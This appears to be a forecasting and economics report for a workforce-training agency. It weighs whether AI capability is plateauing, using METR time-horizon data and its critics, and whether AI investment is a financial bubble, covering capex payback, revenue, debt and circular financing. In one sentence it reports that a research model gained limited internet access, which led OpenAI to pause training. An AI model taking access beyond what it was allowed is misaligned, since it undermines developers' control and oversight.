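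Changing the set of test tasks can change the results considerably. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Of the 31 tasks thought to take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

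### The critics of the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found instead that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily, so extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result makes the very fast doubling since 2024 a doubtful baseline, because the leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range during that period. Slower doubling afterwards could reflect the steeper rise in difficulty for longer tasks.

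The human times have also drawn criticism because METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who failed and for tasks that few people attempted. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Someone testing for a plateau can therefore rely on the trend more than on any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

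The broadest criticism of METR's chart concerns how realistic its tasks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR accepts part of this criticism. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

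Naam acknowledges three objections. The extrapolation uses Epoch AI's index to estimate horizons that METR has not measured, and the index may convert badly into hours. Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that supplied the data. And some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of them have no solution, no model can reach 80% overall, and even a very capable model will appear to have a tiny 80% horizon.

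Even if Naam is right about the level, that doesn't show a plateau, because a model that can handle only short tasks at work may still be improving quickly. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is more relevant to whether progress is stalling, but a few months of data is weak evidence.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

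Suppose that the time horizon has been doubling every four months and now starts to double every eight. After *t* months, the old trend would have produced *t*/4 doublings, but the model has managed only *t*/8. The shortfall is

*t*/4 − *t*/8 = *t*/8 doublings.

Suppose also that each measurement has a standard error (the typical distance between a reading and the truth) of half a doubling. Analysts often wait for a gap of two standard errors, here one doubling, before they take it seriously. The shortfall reaches that size after eight months.

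| Months since the slowdown | Doublings on the old trend | Actual doublings | Shortfall in standard errors | Chance that the measured shortfall exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 84% |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 98% |

The last column matters because the reading at eight months is as likely to fall above the true value as below it, so an observer has only an even chance of seeing a gap that large by then.

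Half a doubling is a realistic error for a test that still includes tasks too hard for the models. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so the standard error was about half a doubling. For Opus 4.6, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, which would lengthen the wait from eight months to about fifteen. The calculation also treats the old trend as exact, although it is an estimate. On the other hand, METR gives every model the same tasks, so some errors cancel out when it compares two models.

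In the meantime, a planner can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that this slowdown has begun. If that probability starts at 20% and the measured shortfall after four months is half a doubling, exactly what the slowdown predicts, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 and the probability rises to 29%. A shortfall of one doubling after eight months gives a ratio of about 7.4 and raises the probability from 20% to 65%. An observer who instead declares a stall whenever a release falls two standard errors below the trend has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in ten releases, if the releases' errors are independent.

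The agency could therefore probably detect a slowdown that started in January 2027 by a review in January 2028, provided the tests were still hard enough to measure further progress. When it signs its first contracts, it probably won't yet be able to detect a slowdown that started in the summer of 2026. The measurements up to November 2026 are strong evidence against a plateau that began in 2025, but much weaker evidence about one that began a few months ago.

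### Three earlier pauses in the news

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place on the index longer than any other model. Anyone tracking only new records would have seen no change in that time. Progress then sped up with the reasoning models.

In late 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger models. The reports concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They may well have been correct. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a jump around March 2026. But by then developers had found other ways to improve their models, such as putting more effort into reinforcement learning and letting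 models use more compute on each answer. Capability as a whole sped up even though pretraining had stalled for at least one company, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since the start of 2024 is 89 days.

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from the previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes, set by Grok 4. Commenters on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, took the results as evidence against the forecast that horizons would grow faster and faster. One commenter could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by that point, and concluded that there had been no very large jump. Greenblatt also calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days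 in 2025, faster than the historical pace of about 210 days.

So the evidence counted against an explosion but did not establish a plateau. The measurement was also unstable. METR later put GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set of tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months after GPT-5's release, a doubling every three and a half months.

Forecasters who expected fast progress made mistakes too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought a figure above 100 hours was more likely, if anyone could still measure it. Cotra also doubts that the measure means much at that length, because people can usually split a project lasting months into smaller pieces. The time horizon could therefore become useless while AI is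 still improving.

### Inputs that could run short

Test results reveal a slowdown only months after it starts, so tracking the inputs to AI development is useful too. These inputs grow exponentially, which makes the date of a shortage easier to estimate than the limit itself. For example, a hypothetical developer's largest training run costs 2 billion in 2026 and triples in cost each year, reaching 54 billion in 2029. If investors refuse to put more than 50 billion into one model, the developer reaches that limit just before 2029. Doubling the limit to 100 billion delays the shortage by less than eight months. An error in the growth rate matters more. If costs only double each year, they take nearly five years to reach 50 billion.

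Progress can continue even if one input runs short. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the growth in the time horizon comes from more compute and half from better methods. If compute stops growing and methods keep improving at the same pace, the doubling time goes from four months to eight, the same slowdown as in the detection example.

The most recent estimate comes from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, to about October 2027. The estimate applies only to Anthropic, and METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and may have missed some.

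Of the possible limits on AI progress, a shortage of data has the earliest published date. The estimate mentioned earlier is that high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. This is less serious for tasks where a program can mark a model's attempts, because reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own practice material. The shortage would be worse in work such as advising a client, where nobody can mark thousands of attempts cheaply. If text runs out, progress is likely to become more uneven across different kinds of work before it stops.

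Construction time limits the supply of power and compute. Chip factories, grid connections and power stations can take years to build, so a developer that wants far more electricity in 2029 has to arrange much of it soon. Outsiders get some early warning from permits, grid applications and equipment orders. Cancelled orders are ambiguous because the developer may have run out of sites or found a way to manage with fewer chips.

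Money is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. No company can keep doubling its capital expenditure every two years unless its revenue grows too. How much it can spend depends on what investors believe about future revenue, and a funding collapse could reduce that amount within weeks, long before chips or electricity ran out.

A shortage of research ideas can't be counted directly, as a backlog of permits can. The best sign of one would be developers spending more compute and staff time for each further gain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's report on Anthropic as finding no strong diminishing returns so far.

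### Models held back and deliberate delays

Public test results can flatten while capability keeps growing, because companies do not release everything they build. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Results also appear late. METR made its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later (METR, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow by more than a third of a doubling during a delay of that length.

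This problem could get worse in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If the pause lasts, a chart of public models will show no progress at Anthropic, even if its unreleased models are improving. An outsider can check for this by plotting public models separately from evaluators' results for unreleased ones, as *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) does with METR's data on Anthropic. If only the public line flattens, the cause is release policy. The check fails when the company also withholds the results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

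Companies can also slow development itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the announcement of the release pause, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend).

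Neither delay is evidence of a technical limit or long enough to look like a plateau. If OpenAI lost 11 days of progress during its 11-day pause, its horizon would fall behind the four-month trend by less than a tenth of a doubling. Losing six weeks would put a developer about a third of a doubling behind, which is still less than one standard error. Anthropic's loss is probably smaller than that because it is continuing its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

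A short delay moves the trend line to the right, after which progress can resume at the old pace, while a plateau makes the line less steep. A series of delays, or a law that stopped large training runs for years, could have the same effect as a plateau. But a company or a legislature can reverse its decision at any time, and developers may then catch up quickly with chips and ideas they have accumulated in the meantime. The agency should therefore log each announced pause with its start date, expected end and the work that continues, and check that log before it attributes a weak year to technical limits.

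## Testing whether AI is financially overvalued

Investors could be paying too much for AI whether or not its capabilities are stalling, so the agency needs a second test that uses prices, revenues and debts. The result matters for its courses because data-centre construction employs electricians, and if AI revenue can never cover what the builders are spending, some of those jobs may end before the agency's students qualify.

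### Price minus fundamental value

An asset's fundamental value is what its future cash payments are worth today. Investors discount each payment, which means they reduce it to allow for the wait and the risk. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 now. A bubble is whatever part of the price this value does not explain:

bubble = price − fundamental value

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, trace the idea to the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that an asset has a bubble if its price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow. Such a price can persist for some time even if every buyer knows the asset is overpriced, because they may still expect to sell it for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a share has a fundamental value of 80 and a price of 100, so the bubble is 20. Buyers who want a 10% return will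 pay for the bubble only if they expect it to reach 22 in a year. If they also think it has a 20% chance of bursting by then, they must expect it to reach 27.5 if it doesn't, because 80% × 27.5 = 22.

### Why nobody can observe fundamental value

Anyone can look up a price, but fundamental value depends on payments that haven't happened yet. For a company whose payments grow at a steady rate forever, the standard formula is

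value = next year's payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A hypothetical company will pay a dividend of $4 per share next year. If the dividend then grows 6% a year indefinitely and the discount rate is 10%, the share is worth $100. With 4% growth and the same discount rate, it is worth $67. With 6% growth and a 9% discount rate, it is worth $133. So if the share trades at $100, three careful analysts could call it correctly priced, 50% too expensive, or 25% too cheap.

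To test whether a market sets the right price, a researcher first needs a model of what the right price is. If the market price and the model disagree, either could be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem in *My Life in Finance*. It is especially bad for AI because experts disagree about the growth rate the model should assume. An analyst who expects rapid transformation and one who expects slow adoption can read the same accounts and reach opposite conclusions about whether there is a bubble.

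Wang and Chen suggest estimating fundamental value under several scenarios and looking for a gap between price and value that persists and widens. They then suggest checking whether other evidence, such as weak revenue or heavy borrowing, also indicates that prices are too high. They don't claim to have solved the problem of identifying overvaluation.

### How a fair price can rise and fall like a bubble

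Even a price that doubles and then halves does not prove that investors were irrational. Uncertainty about growth can raise a fair price by itself. Suppose investors in the invented company think growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. The share would be worth 67 at 4% growth and 200 at 8%, so a fair price today is the average, 133. That is a third more than the share would be worth if investors were certain of 6% growth, the average of the two rates. If they then learn that growth will be 4%, the price halves, even though the earlier price was fair given what they knew.

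Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this effect in earlier work on technology shares. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) infers from their models that AI share prices will fall relative to measures such as earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The models do not predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, added a second mechanism. At first, only a few firms use a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Its failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, so investors can protect themselves by also holding other shares. At this stage, good news raises the share price because it raises expected profits. But it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology. Once that happens, a disappointment would hurt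 nearly everyone at once, and investors can no longer diversify the risk away. They demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for the same profits.

A share's price can fall even when the technology is doing better than investors expected, if the discount rate also rises. For example, a share that investors expect to pay 100 in ten years is worth 46 at a discount rate of 8%. If good news raises the expected payment to 130 but the discount rate rises to 12%, the share is worth only 42. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with their model in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares from 1992 to 2005.

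Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute this second mechanism. In the version of the model that produces a bubble-like price, the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, which makes the risk jump. When Gutierrez and Ready let firms choose when to adopt, the risk builds gradually and, under the original model's main assumptions, the share price rises throughout. They also point out that the mechanism requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, whereas the profitability of internet companies fell sharply as their shares collapsed.

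Their criticism doesn't undermine the first effect, so high AI prices could be a fair response to uncertainty. But the agency shouldn't assume that a large fall in those prices would mean only that AI had succeeded.

### What happened after earlier run-ups

Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested this claim in *Bubbles for Fama*, using American share returns from 1926 to 2014. They divided the market into 48 industries and looked for run-ups, in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more at some point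 in the next two years.

Of the 40 run-ups in the study, 21 ended in a crash. In an average two-year period, an industry had only a 14% chance of a crash. Larger run-ups were more likely to end in a crash, both in the United States and in data from 31 other countries.

| Minimum two-year return, both in total and above the market | Chance of a crash within two years, United States | Chance of a crash within two years, other countries |
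|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Yet an investor who bought every American industry whose shares had just doubled would have done no worse than the market. The average return was 7% over the first year and zero over two years. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, but the other 19 gained 46%. American health shares, for instance, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for the next three years.

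Even a correct prediction of a crash could be expensive to act on. In the run-ups that ended in a crash, prices rose by another 30% on average from the date Greenwood and colleagues could first identify them to the peak. Their method would have flagged German technology shares in March 1998, 23 months before the peak. Average returns looked worse after run-ups of 150%, but the American data included only 15 of those, too few for much confidence.

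Run-ups were more likely to end in a crash when volatility had increased, companies had issued a lot of new shares, price rises had accelerated, and newer firms had outperformed older ones. Sales growth did not help to identify the American crashes, so growth in AI revenue is not proof of safety.

The 40 cases provide less evidence than they appear to, because several belong to the same boom. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as separate cases, although all four were part of the dot-com bubble.

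The agency could apply the same screen to a group of AI shares. If they had doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, the starting estimate for a 40% fall in the next two years would be about one-half. The agency could then check the warning signs. One of them, companies issuing shares, is certainly present. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, raised $81.34 billion in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), that beat the $75 billion record that the rocket company SpaceX had set only in June.

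### How much the spending has to earn

Spending on data centres is easier to judge than share prices, because owners have to recover that spending within a few years, while share prices depend on profits expected decades from now.

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs study, estimates AI capital expenditure in 2026 at $765 billion. It starts with analysts' forecasts of data-centre sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and adds the other chips, buildings and power equipment that those sales imply. The estimate therefore measures how much companies are building and assumes nothing about how much AI their customers will buy. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives totals that cover different spending. It puts spending by the largest American cloud companies at about $800 billion, some of it unrelated to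 AI, and AI investment worldwide at over $1 trillion.

If an outlay earns the same amount every year for *n* years and then becomes worthless, the amount it must earn to return a rate *r* is

yearly income = outlay × *r* ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ)

A $765 billion outlay with a five-year life must earn about $202 billion a year to give investors a 10% annual return. Of that, $153 billion repays the original money in five equal parts, and the other $49 billion is the investors' return. With a three-year life, the same outlay must earn about $308 billion a year.

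The most important assumption here is the asset's useful life, which nobody knows. Lee and Greenbaum report that companies usually expect AI chips to last four to six years. A chip that still works after that can cost more to run than it earns, because newer chips do far more for the same money. Nvidia now releases a new design every year. But older chips can handle less demanding work, and when Lee and Greenbaum wrote in May 2026, rental prices for old Nvidia chips were still high enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. They warn that these prices may only reflect a shortage of new chips.

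Some of the money buys buildings and power equipment rather than chips. Companies usually write off buildings over about 20 years and power equipment over 25 or more. For illustration, the last column of the table below assumes that 60% of the outlay buys chips and 40% buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years.

| Life of the chips | Yearly income needed if everything wears out with the chips | Yearly income needed if 40% of the outlay lasts 20 years |
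|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $308 billion | $221 billion |
| 4 years | $241 billion | $181 billion |
| 5 years | $202 billion | $157 billion |
| 6 years | $176 billion | $141 billion |
| 7 years | $157 billion | $130 billion |

The buildings last longer, but that helps only if they suit later chips. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centres designed less than two years earlier may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

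All these figures are income after running costs. If electricity, staff and other costs take half of revenue (again an illustration), $202 billion of income requires $404 billion of revenue. Delay raises the required income further. If the assets earn nothing for the first two years of their five-year life, they must earn $372 billion in each of the remaining three to give the same 10% return.

The $765 billion is one year's spending. If companies spent that much every year on assets that last five years, by the fifth year they would own five years' worth of equipment and would have to earn about $1 trillion a year from all of it. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, spending rises to $1.6 trillion a year by 2031.

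### What AI earns now

The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers of AI models, gives a rough idea of what customers pay. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Their combined annualised revenue is about $118 billion, compared with the $202 billion of income that a single year's spending needs.

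The comparison leaves out money that Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI through their own products and better-targeted advertising, most of which they don't report separately. Also, much of the equipment that companies bought in 2026 isn't running yet. Adding the cloud companies' sales to the developers' wouldn't fix the problem, because it would count the same money twice when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for compute.

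Revenue is also growing. If a developer keeps half of its revenue after running costs, the $118 billion would have to grow about 3.4 times to support the 2026 outlay alone. That would take less than two years if revenue doubled every year.

OpenAI's recent figures show why nobody should take that for granted. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company passes on $30. Accounting rules can allow the developer to report revenue of either $100 or $30, depending on the contract, but it has only $30 to cover its costs. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report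 that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI shares fell after the correction. Because of this difference in accounting, the $50 billion and the $68 billion above are not quite comparable.

The $50 billion was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, after growth of 50% between the second and third quarters. According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates the figure by combining revenue from current subscriptions with a projection of what customers will spend on usage over a year. Because a projection can change quickly, two flat months are a warning but don't establish a trend. OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing rapidly. Some of its customers may also have moved to Anthropic, which earned slightly more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Losing customers to a competitor would be bad for OpenAI's investors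 but would be weak evidence about total demand for AI.

### From chips to applications

Each layer of the AI industry has its own customers and debts, so one can be overvalued while another is not.

Chip makers have the strongest profits. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in the quarter it reported in May 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. It keeps roughly 75% of the price of a data-centre chip after production costs. But Nvidia's revenue is its customers' capital expenditure, so it is evidence that they are building data centres, not that those data centres will recover their costs. Buyers may also order more chips than they need during a shortage and cancel later.

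Cloud companies have profitable older businesses, but spending on AI is using up their cash. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned more than $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash left after that spending. Alphabet's was negative for a second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left in the quarter, partly because it couldn't build as fast as it wanted. PIMCO, a large bond investor, estimates that capital expenditure will take about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023.

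To fill the gap, the four companies and Oracle, another cloud provider, borrowed $326 billion in 2026, three times the 2025 total. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has sold bonds that run to 2065 and Alphabet a 100-year note. The chips will be scrap decades before those debts are due, so the lenders are relying on each company's whole business for repayment.

Specialist data-centre companies have no such business to fall back on, and lenders have begun to treat them differently. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays about 7% on 96% of its debt, mainly because most of its contracted customers have top credit ratings. But Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that buyers of the plain bonds that fund CoreWeave's next data centres now want 15% to 16%. This increase is the clearest sign from late 2026 that some investors have changed their minds.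 By the payback formula, $1 billion of equipment with a five-year life must earn $244 million a year at 7% and $298 million at 15%. A data centre can therefore be profitable for an owner that borrows at 7% but lose money for one that borrows at 15%, even with the same customers.

Model developers' accounts need careful reading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of the loss was not cash. In the first half of the year, $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and this charge grows as the company becomes more valuable. Its operating loss for those six months was $693 million. Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026)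 puts its committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. According to Global Rift, Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of an earlier, smaller total of commitments, and nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers.

Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Global Rift puts OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and reports that the company does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030.

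An AI developer's share price is hard to compare with its fundamental value, but an analyst can calculate the revenue growth needed to justify the price. Anthropic closed its first day of trading with a value of about $1.76 trillion. If investors want 10% a year and receive no dividends, the company must be worth about $2.8 trillion after five years. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit and the company keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $450 billion, which means growth of 46% a year from the third quarter's annualized revenue. If it kept only 15%, it would need growth of 62% a year. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than either rate, although from a far smaller base. Someone who thinks competition will hold margins down has reason to consider the shares expensive even if they expect AI to spread quickly.

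The evidence is thinnest for applications, the products that other companies build on top of the models. Wang and Chen expect the widest range of outcomes here. A product deeply embedded in a hospital's or bank's work may keep its customers for years, but one that only passes questions to another company's model is easy to replace. Surveys they cite find that many firms use AI but struggle to turn trials into large, measurable gains. If those firms give up on AI, revenue falls in every layer below.

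### Money that goes round in a circle

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 billion in a model developer. The developer spends all of it on compute from a cloud company, which spends 8 billion of that on the chip maker's products. The cloud company reports 10 billion in revenue and the chip maker reports 8 billion, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything. If outside customers then pay the developer 3 billion, only that 3 billion is evidence that people will pay for AI.

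Such deals are legal and can make sense. A supplier may know better than a bank whether its customer will succeed, and if enough outside customers turn up, everyone does well. But if too few do, the companies in the circle will get into trouble together. Because these companies depend on each other for sales, their sales figures are not independent pieces of evidence.

Several of the financial links between AI companies are public. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, which committed in its draft prospectus to spend about $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the industry's finances, concludes from Microsoft's disclosures that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the 2026 financial year.

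How much this matters depends on where the developers get their money. Anthropic had positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so its customers were covering its running costs. OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, so they fund part of its spending on compute, and that funding could stop if they lost confidence.

### The case for a bubble

In the satirical *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)*, Zitron (2026) imagines a finance chief telling the head of a cloud company that it can't afford to keep buying chips at its present rate, that AI isn't producing much cash, and that most of the chips it has bought haven't been installed. The serious argument is that if a few loss-making developers provide most of the demand for AI compute, the cloud companies' AI revenue is only as secure as those developers' next funding rounds. The cloud companies are meanwhile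 borrowing to build more capacity for them.

Global Rift accepts that demand is real and growing fast, but expects the test to come in 2027 and 2028, when depreciation, refinancing and compute contracts will all fall due. Investors could lose money even if the technology is useful, as investors in railways and telecoms networks did, although those networks went on to serve the public for generations.

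This case is weakest on timing. Cloud companies with large profits from other businesses can fund disappointing projects for years, and Greenwood and colleagues found that markets can keep rising long after a run-up becomes obvious. The argument also depends on demand staying concentrated, but Anthropic's growth suggests that many customers outside the circle are willing to pay.

### The case against

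The main reason to doubt a general bubble is that the leading companies have large revenues and, in chips, high profits (Wang and Chen). Many dot-com companies had neither. Gutierrez and Ready compared the shares held by five large AI funds with older parts of the American market from October 2022 to December 2025. The AI companies' share prices rose much faster, but so did their profits relative to shareholders' investment. During the dot-com collapse, prices and profitability fell together.

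Goldman Sachs has argued that the biggest cloud companies have strong balance sheets, and that equipment shortages or weak investor appetite would limit their spending before a lack of cash did. It calculated that they would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the telecoms boom, which was reassuring when forecasts were lower. Planned spending is now above $740 billion and three of the four largest spenders report negative free cash flow, so the comparison now supports the case that AI is overvalued.

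The profit figures are also imperfect because a chip maker records its profit when it sells a chip, but the buyer spreads the cost over about five years. During a building boom, the industry's combined profits therefore look better than they will once buyers have recorded the full cost. The comparison by Gutierrez and Ready also ends before most of the borrowing in 2026.

In May 2026, Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas. They were most concerned about AI developers' private valuations, applications with little profit, and speculative data centres. The evidence since then fits that description better than it fits a bubble everywhere or no bubble at all. Specialist data-centre companies and OpenAI look the most exposed, because both need new money from outsiders who have become harder to persuade. The large cloud companies could survive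 a poor return on their AI spending, although their shareholders might lose money.

For the agency, which layer of the AI industry is at risk matters more than whether AI as a whole is overvalued. In the invented example, local employers expect 600 vacancies for electricians in 2029. Of these, 150 depend on data centres, and 100 of those depend on one builder that can borrow only at 15%. These 100 jobs are at risk even if Nvidia's shares never fall. The agency can discover this risk by asking the builder who is paying for the work.

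## Telling a crash from a stall

Suppose, in the invented example, that AI shares lose 40% of their value in March 2028. Someone on the agency's board will propose moving money back into accounting courses, arguing that AI has been a disappointment. Whether that is wise depends on whether the software is still getting better at keeping books, which share prices don't show.

### The four combinations

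A stall (another word for a plateau) and a crash can each happen with or without the other.

If a crash and a stall both happen, much better models stop arriving, investors give up on the growth they had paid for, and developers cut back. Clerical jobs last longer than the agency feared. But firms still have the existing models, probably at lower prices, so some automation continues.

A stall without a crash requires customers to keep finding new uses for existing models, and they have plenty of room to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. Developers would also save money if they stopped paying for ever larger training runs.

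In a crash with continued progress, investors lose money because they paid too much, borrowed too much or backed companies that lost customers to cheaper rivals, but researchers keep improving the models. This is hard for the agency because office jobs keep disappearing and more people need retraining, while the treasury has less to spend.

If neither happens, the outcome depends on how fast firms adopt AI and whether AI begins to speed up its own development. The agency therefore divides this case into gradual adoption and rapid transformation, which gives it five working scenarios in all.

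### The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002

The best-known crash in which the technology kept progressing followed the internet boom. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre across the United States and under the oceans. Many people in the industry repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who collected traffic data at the time, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles once a year grows 8-fold.

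The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. WorldCom, one of the largest telecoms carriers, filed for what was then the biggest bankruptcy in American history. Shares in Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, lost almost 90% of their value and did not pass their old high until December 2025. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 suggested that less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use.

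Yet internet use kept growing. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on the main American networks quadrupled in two years, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002. The number of high-speed connections in the United States rose from about 7 million to 20 million over the same period. Anyone who judged the technology by its share prices would have wrongly concluded that it was failing.

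Technical progress added to investors' losses. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, each carrying its own signal, so every strand could carry far more than its owner had planned for. Capacity exceeded demand, and prices fell. In a hypothetical case where traffic quadruples but the price per unit drops by 80%, the carriers' revenue falls by a fifth while their debts stay the same.

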